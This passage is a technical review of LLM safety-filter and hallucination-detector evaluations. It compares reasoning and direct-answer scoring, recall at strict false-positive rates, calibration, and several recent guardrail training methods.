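Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless examples. In a test set with 300 of them, a 1% rate allows three false alarms, so one odd message can move the cutoff for flagging a long way. The cutoff can also go out of date when a developer updates the underlying model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines filters that keep their old cutoff after such an update, and counts it as damage when the false positive rate at least doubles or falls to half or less.

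### The effect of reasoning on a fine-tuned safety filter

Chegini and colleagues compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. To get a score, they added the beginning of a formatted answer to the prompt and read the probabilities the model gave to "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word. With reasoning on, they did this after the model finished reasoning.

In their main safety test, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 128,000 examples with written reasoning, then tested it on nine public datasets. With reasoning, average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.6%, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. The table applies their average recall at four false positive rates to 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages.

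| False positive rate | False alarms | Harmful messages caught without reasoning | Harmful messages caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 198 | 37 |
| 1% | 100 | 400 | 138 |
| 3% | 300 | 548 | 322 |
| 5% | 500 | 626 | 460 |

At the 1% false-alarm rate, the filter without reasoning flags 500 messages, of which 80% are harmful. With reasoning, it flags 238, of which 58% are harmful. At the default cutoff, the reasoning filter would catch 769 harmful messages but raise 1,530 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

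These are averages over nine datasets, each with its own cutoff. A real filter usually has a single cutoff for all its traffic and might do worse. Still, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was lower with reasoning on all nine datasets, and it was zero on two of them.

A better cutoff score for flagging messages would probably remove much of reasoning's lead in accuracy. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averaged 0.884 without reasoning and 0.855 with it, so the filter ranked messages better when it answered directly. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, direct answers had the better ranking (0.950 against 0.921) but were much less accurate (66.6% against 81.4%). This suggests that the default cutoff of 0.5 was wrong for direct answers, perhaps because the filter had learned from examples with reasoning.

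Chegini and colleagues also tested eight models on the safety datasets without fine-tuning them. Reasoning lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate in all eight, by 2 to 24 points. For Llama 3 8B, the loss was about 2 points before fine-tuning and 26 after. Fine-tuning lowered its recall with reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8% and raised its recall without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0%.

### Hallucination detectors

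Reasoning is more likely to help here, because checking an answer against a document can require comparing several facts. Lynx-8B, a detector fine-tuned to reason, was 83.0% accurate with reasoning and 71.9% without, and its overall ranking was also better. But at a 1% false positive rate, its recall was lower with reasoning (35.4% against 46.5%). At 5%, recall was slightly higher with reasoning (60.5% against 59.0%), and at 15% it was six points higher. Whether reasoning improves this detector therefore depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept.

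Reasoning can also improve recall when the false alarm rate is held to 1%. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the sound answers at the default cutoff, so a stricter cutoff had few confident mistakes to exclude.

### Why mistakes look as certain as correct answers

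To find the source of the confident mistakes, Chegini and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning after every token and asked for a verdict. In one example, a user made a harmless request for the script of a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The model, which had not been trained for the task, first gave a 9% probability that the request was unsafe. The probability fell to about 0% while the reasoning described a creative project that could be educational, then jumped to 37% just after the word "However". The model went on to write that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, and by the end the probability was 99%. The probability for the message "Hey, I have a query" similarly rose from 0% to 99% after the model wrote that the message could come before a harmful request.

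When a model reasons first, it gives its verdict after text that already argues for it. Once the model has written that users may meet unsafe content, "Unsafe" is almost the only word that fits. The label's probability then mostly reflects whether the label agrees with the argument, and a weak argument can produce as high a probability as a strong one. In the fine-tuned filter, most scores with reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9, for both right and wrong answers. Without reasoning, more of the scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the wrong answers tended to be among them.

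The same climb appears when Chegini and colleagues average the probabilities over all false alarms. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because false alarms by definition end above the cutoff, so an average that starts below it has to rise. The climb doesn't show that reasoning creates false alarms, and in their counts for the untrained Llama 3 8B, reasoning reduced them at the default cutoff. Of 8,474 harmless examples, the model flagged 1,095 without reasoning and 453 with it. Reasoning cleared 705 of the false alarms and added 63 new ones. It also made the model miss many more harmful examples, so accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. Reasoning can thus reduce false alarms at the default cutoff and still make the remaining ones harder to exclude with a stricter cutoff.

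Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found the same polarisation in a 3-billion-parameter reasoning filter that reads both images and text. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, and at a 1% false positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall. When the filter wrote its reasoning five times for each input, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Counting the verdicts over several attempts would therefore add few intermediate scores.

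### Combining both scores

The simplest remedy that Chegini and colleagues tested is to score each input twice, once with reasoning and once without, and average the results. This could help with the YouTube request. If its direct score were the 9% that the model started from, averaging that with the 99% it got after reasoning would give 54%. A harmful message that scored 80% directly and 99% after reasoning would average about 90%, so a cutoff could separate the two. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for models not fine-tuned for these tasks.

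| Model and task | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 51.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), hallucinations | 51.3 | 35.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, safety | 36.1 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, safety | 31.8 | 29.5 | 31.9 |

For hallucinations, averaging beat both modes on recall and matched reasoning on accuracy. QwQ-32B was 86.0% accurate with the averaged score, 85.8% with reasoning alone and 81.4% without it. For safety, averaging did about as well as answering directly, changing recall by between −3 and +1 points across the five ordinary models tested. Chegini and colleagues do not report an averaged score for their fine-tuned filter, where the gap between the modes was largest. Averaging also takes at least as much compute as reasoning, because the model must reason about every input.

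Changes to the prompt helped less. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, but direct answers generally still had higher recall. On another dataset, having Llama 3 8B list reasons for both verdicts before choosing raised recall from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% for direct answers.

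Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worst. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B's average recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 30.6% with scores based on token probabilities but 10.0% with stated scores, and on several datasets stated scores gave zero recall. A model tends to state the same few numbers, so many harmless and harmful messages tie for the top score and no cutoff can separate them.

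### Reasoning and unfamiliar safety policies

The evidence in favour of reasoning filters comes from accuracy and F1 scores. None of the evaluations discussed next (of NVIDIA's reasoning filters, GSPR, LR-Guard and UniGuard) reports recall at a fixed low false positive rate. Their results are therefore evidence about whether reasoning helps a filter apply rules it has not seen before, but they reveal little about how it would behave at a strict cutoff.

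Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a public collection of chatbot prompts and replies, with and without reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written. They tested the filters on standard safety datasets and on custom policies, which are written rules that the filter receives with each input. A custom policy can contradict the training data, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. These are average F1 scores:

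| Training | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, all data | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Reasoning, all data | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Reasoning, 500 examples | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| One sentence of reasoning, all data | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Both modes, answering directly | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Both modes, reasoning first | 0.846 | 0.868 |

Reasoning added about one point on the standard tests and three on custom policies. Nearly all of the gain on custom policies came from one of the two datasets, CoSA, which contains the policies that contradict the training data. F1 there rose from 0.818 to 0.882, well beyond the variation between repeated runs. The standard tests use familiar rules, so a filter can learn what violations look like. With a new rule, the filter has to work out whether the text breaks it, and reasoning may be worth the extra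 computation in those cases.

The study also claims that reasoning filters need little data. The filter trained on 5,000 examples matched the one trained on the full set. The 500-example filter came close only after 50 passes through the same examples, and filters trained on 500 examples with the usual number of passes averaged 0.746. The main results also don't include a label-only filter trained on the same small samples, so they don't show that reasoning reduces the amount of data needed.

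Sreedhar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct labels when it wrote the reasoning. This method badly hurt the vulnerability detector described earlier but did no visible harm to this filter. Most of what an argument about a chatbot message refers to is usually in the message itself, and the researchers also removed reasoning that mentioned the label it had been given. A round of reinforcement learning with GRPO on examples that the filter got right only some of the time lowered its overall score.

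The filter trained both to reason and to answer directly may be the most useful of these. On the standard tests, it did as well answering directly as it did reasoning, and full reasoning made a filter take 171% longer per message. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest answering directly by default and switching reasoning on when the policy changes. If Chegini and colleagues' result carries over, answering directly would also work better at strict cutoffs.

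### Reinforcement learning on safety policies

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, train a filter with GRPO to apply whatever list of policies is in its prompt. The training data cover 167 policies from 19 different rule sets, and the prompt shows a sample of them each time, so the filter can't rely on one fixed list. After a warm-up on 1,383 examples of reasoning, it earns this reward:

R = format × (α₁ × safety + α₂ × category)

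The safety part is 1 if the safe-or-unsafe label is right, and the category part is 1 if the filter names the right policy. The weights on these two parts add up to 1. The format part is normally 1, but it drops to 0.5 if the answer is much longer than its reasoning and to 0 if the format is wrong. With equal weights, a well-formatted answer that correctly calls a message unsafe but names the wrong policy scores 0.5. The category part gives partial credit for the reason behind a verdict, though a filter can name the right policy by luck.

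The table shows average accuracy on four datasets whose policies were not in the training data. RSafe is an earlier reinforcement learning method that the researchers trained on the same data with a fixed list of policies.

| Model | Safe or unsafe | Right policy named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 86.9 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RSafe | 91.6 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSPR | 92.8 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 92.7 | 76.5 |
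| Qwen3-8B, RSafe | 91.8 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSPR | 93.1 | 79.9 |

GSPR greatly improved the older Qwen2.5, but the newer Qwen3 was already nearly as good without training. RSafe's low scores for naming policies are unsurprising because it trained with a fixed list.

The first column is also misleading about false alarms. Most of Qwen2.5's six-point gain comes from HEx-PHI, where accuracy rose from 77.6% to 97.2%. HEx-PHI contains only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also has harmless messages, accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.4%. The accuracy and F1 figures for that dataset imply that GSPR caught about 8 more harmful messages per 100 messages and raised about 12 more false alarms. For Qwen3, they imply about 0.5 more catches and 2 more false alarms per 100 messages. The published scores can't show whether a stricter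 cutoff could undo this increase in false alarms, which an operator with a 1% limit would need to know.

Every version of GSPR that Li, Zeng and colleagues trained writes reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. Some of the benefit on new policies may come from varying the policy list during training.

### Filters without written reasoning

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, which is designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing out any reasoning. A teacher model first writes three passages: the best case that a message is harmless, the best case that it is harmful, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens to the end of the prompt, 8 for each case and 16 for the comparison, and processes them in one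 pass with the message. Training makes the internal state at each group of tokens resemble the teacher's internal state for the matching passage. A separate add-on can turn these states back into text when someone wants an explanation.

Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. It had a higher F1 score than its teacher in six of the nine combinations, but the differences ranged from −1.4 to +1.4 points, so the two performed about equally. When messages arrived one at a time, LR-Guard took 0.5 seconds per message and the teacher took 9.8, making LR-Guard 19.4 times faster.

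The extra tokens affect the verdict. When the researchers replaced the internal states at those positions with states from a different message, the filter's confidence in the correct label generally fell if the other message had the opposite label. The explanations are less dependable. One annotator read the recovered text for 100 messages and found that the text's conclusion disagreed with the filter's verdict in 15 of them.

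With its default decision rule, LR-Guard's false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 40.1%. The highest rate came from the version trained on WildGuardMix and tested on Aegis 2.0, another safety dataset. The same version's rate on WildGuardMix was 6.1%. A cutoff chosen on one kind of traffic can therefore be far too loose for another. Removing the written text may not remove the polarised scores either, because LR-Guard is trained partly to imitate the teacher's label probabilities. If those are nearly all close to 0 or 1, LR-Guard's scores could be too.

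A filter that learns only from labels avoids that risk, and Na built one called ResponseGuard. It has 2 billion parameters and scored 77.3 on chatbot replies, against 76.6 for the 3-billion-parameter reasoning filter. The reasoning filter did better on user messages, 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because of two sets of images. An earlier text-only study by Na found that removing only the reasoning from a filter's training left its accuracy unchanged. ResponseGuard takes 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the reasoning filter takes about 10 seconds. ResponseGuard's scores are spread out enough to adjust the cutoff, but Na does not report its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. When it checked replies sentence by sentence at a cutoff of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies.

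Even a well-spread score can mislead on unfamiliar input. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between a filter's confidence and its accuracy. Every public filter they tested had a calibration error of more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar kind of input, such as logs of an AI agent's actions or a policy supplied by the user.

UniGuard, a filter with 0.6 billion parameters, writes no reasoning. It was trained on 1,000 safety cases, each presented in several forms, such as a user message, a conversation and an agent's log. The training penalises the filter when its confidence on one form differs from the probability it gives to the correct label on the others, and penalises overconfidence more heavily. On three unfamiliar tests, this raised F1 by an average of 45.1 points over the original model and cut calibration error by 35.4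 points. The starting point was low, since a 60.5-point gain on one test means the original model scored below 40 there.

Good calibration does not guarantee good recall at a strict cutoff. If 5% of messages are harmful and a filter gives every message a 5% score, its calibration is perfect, but no cutoff can separate the harmful messages from the harmless ones.
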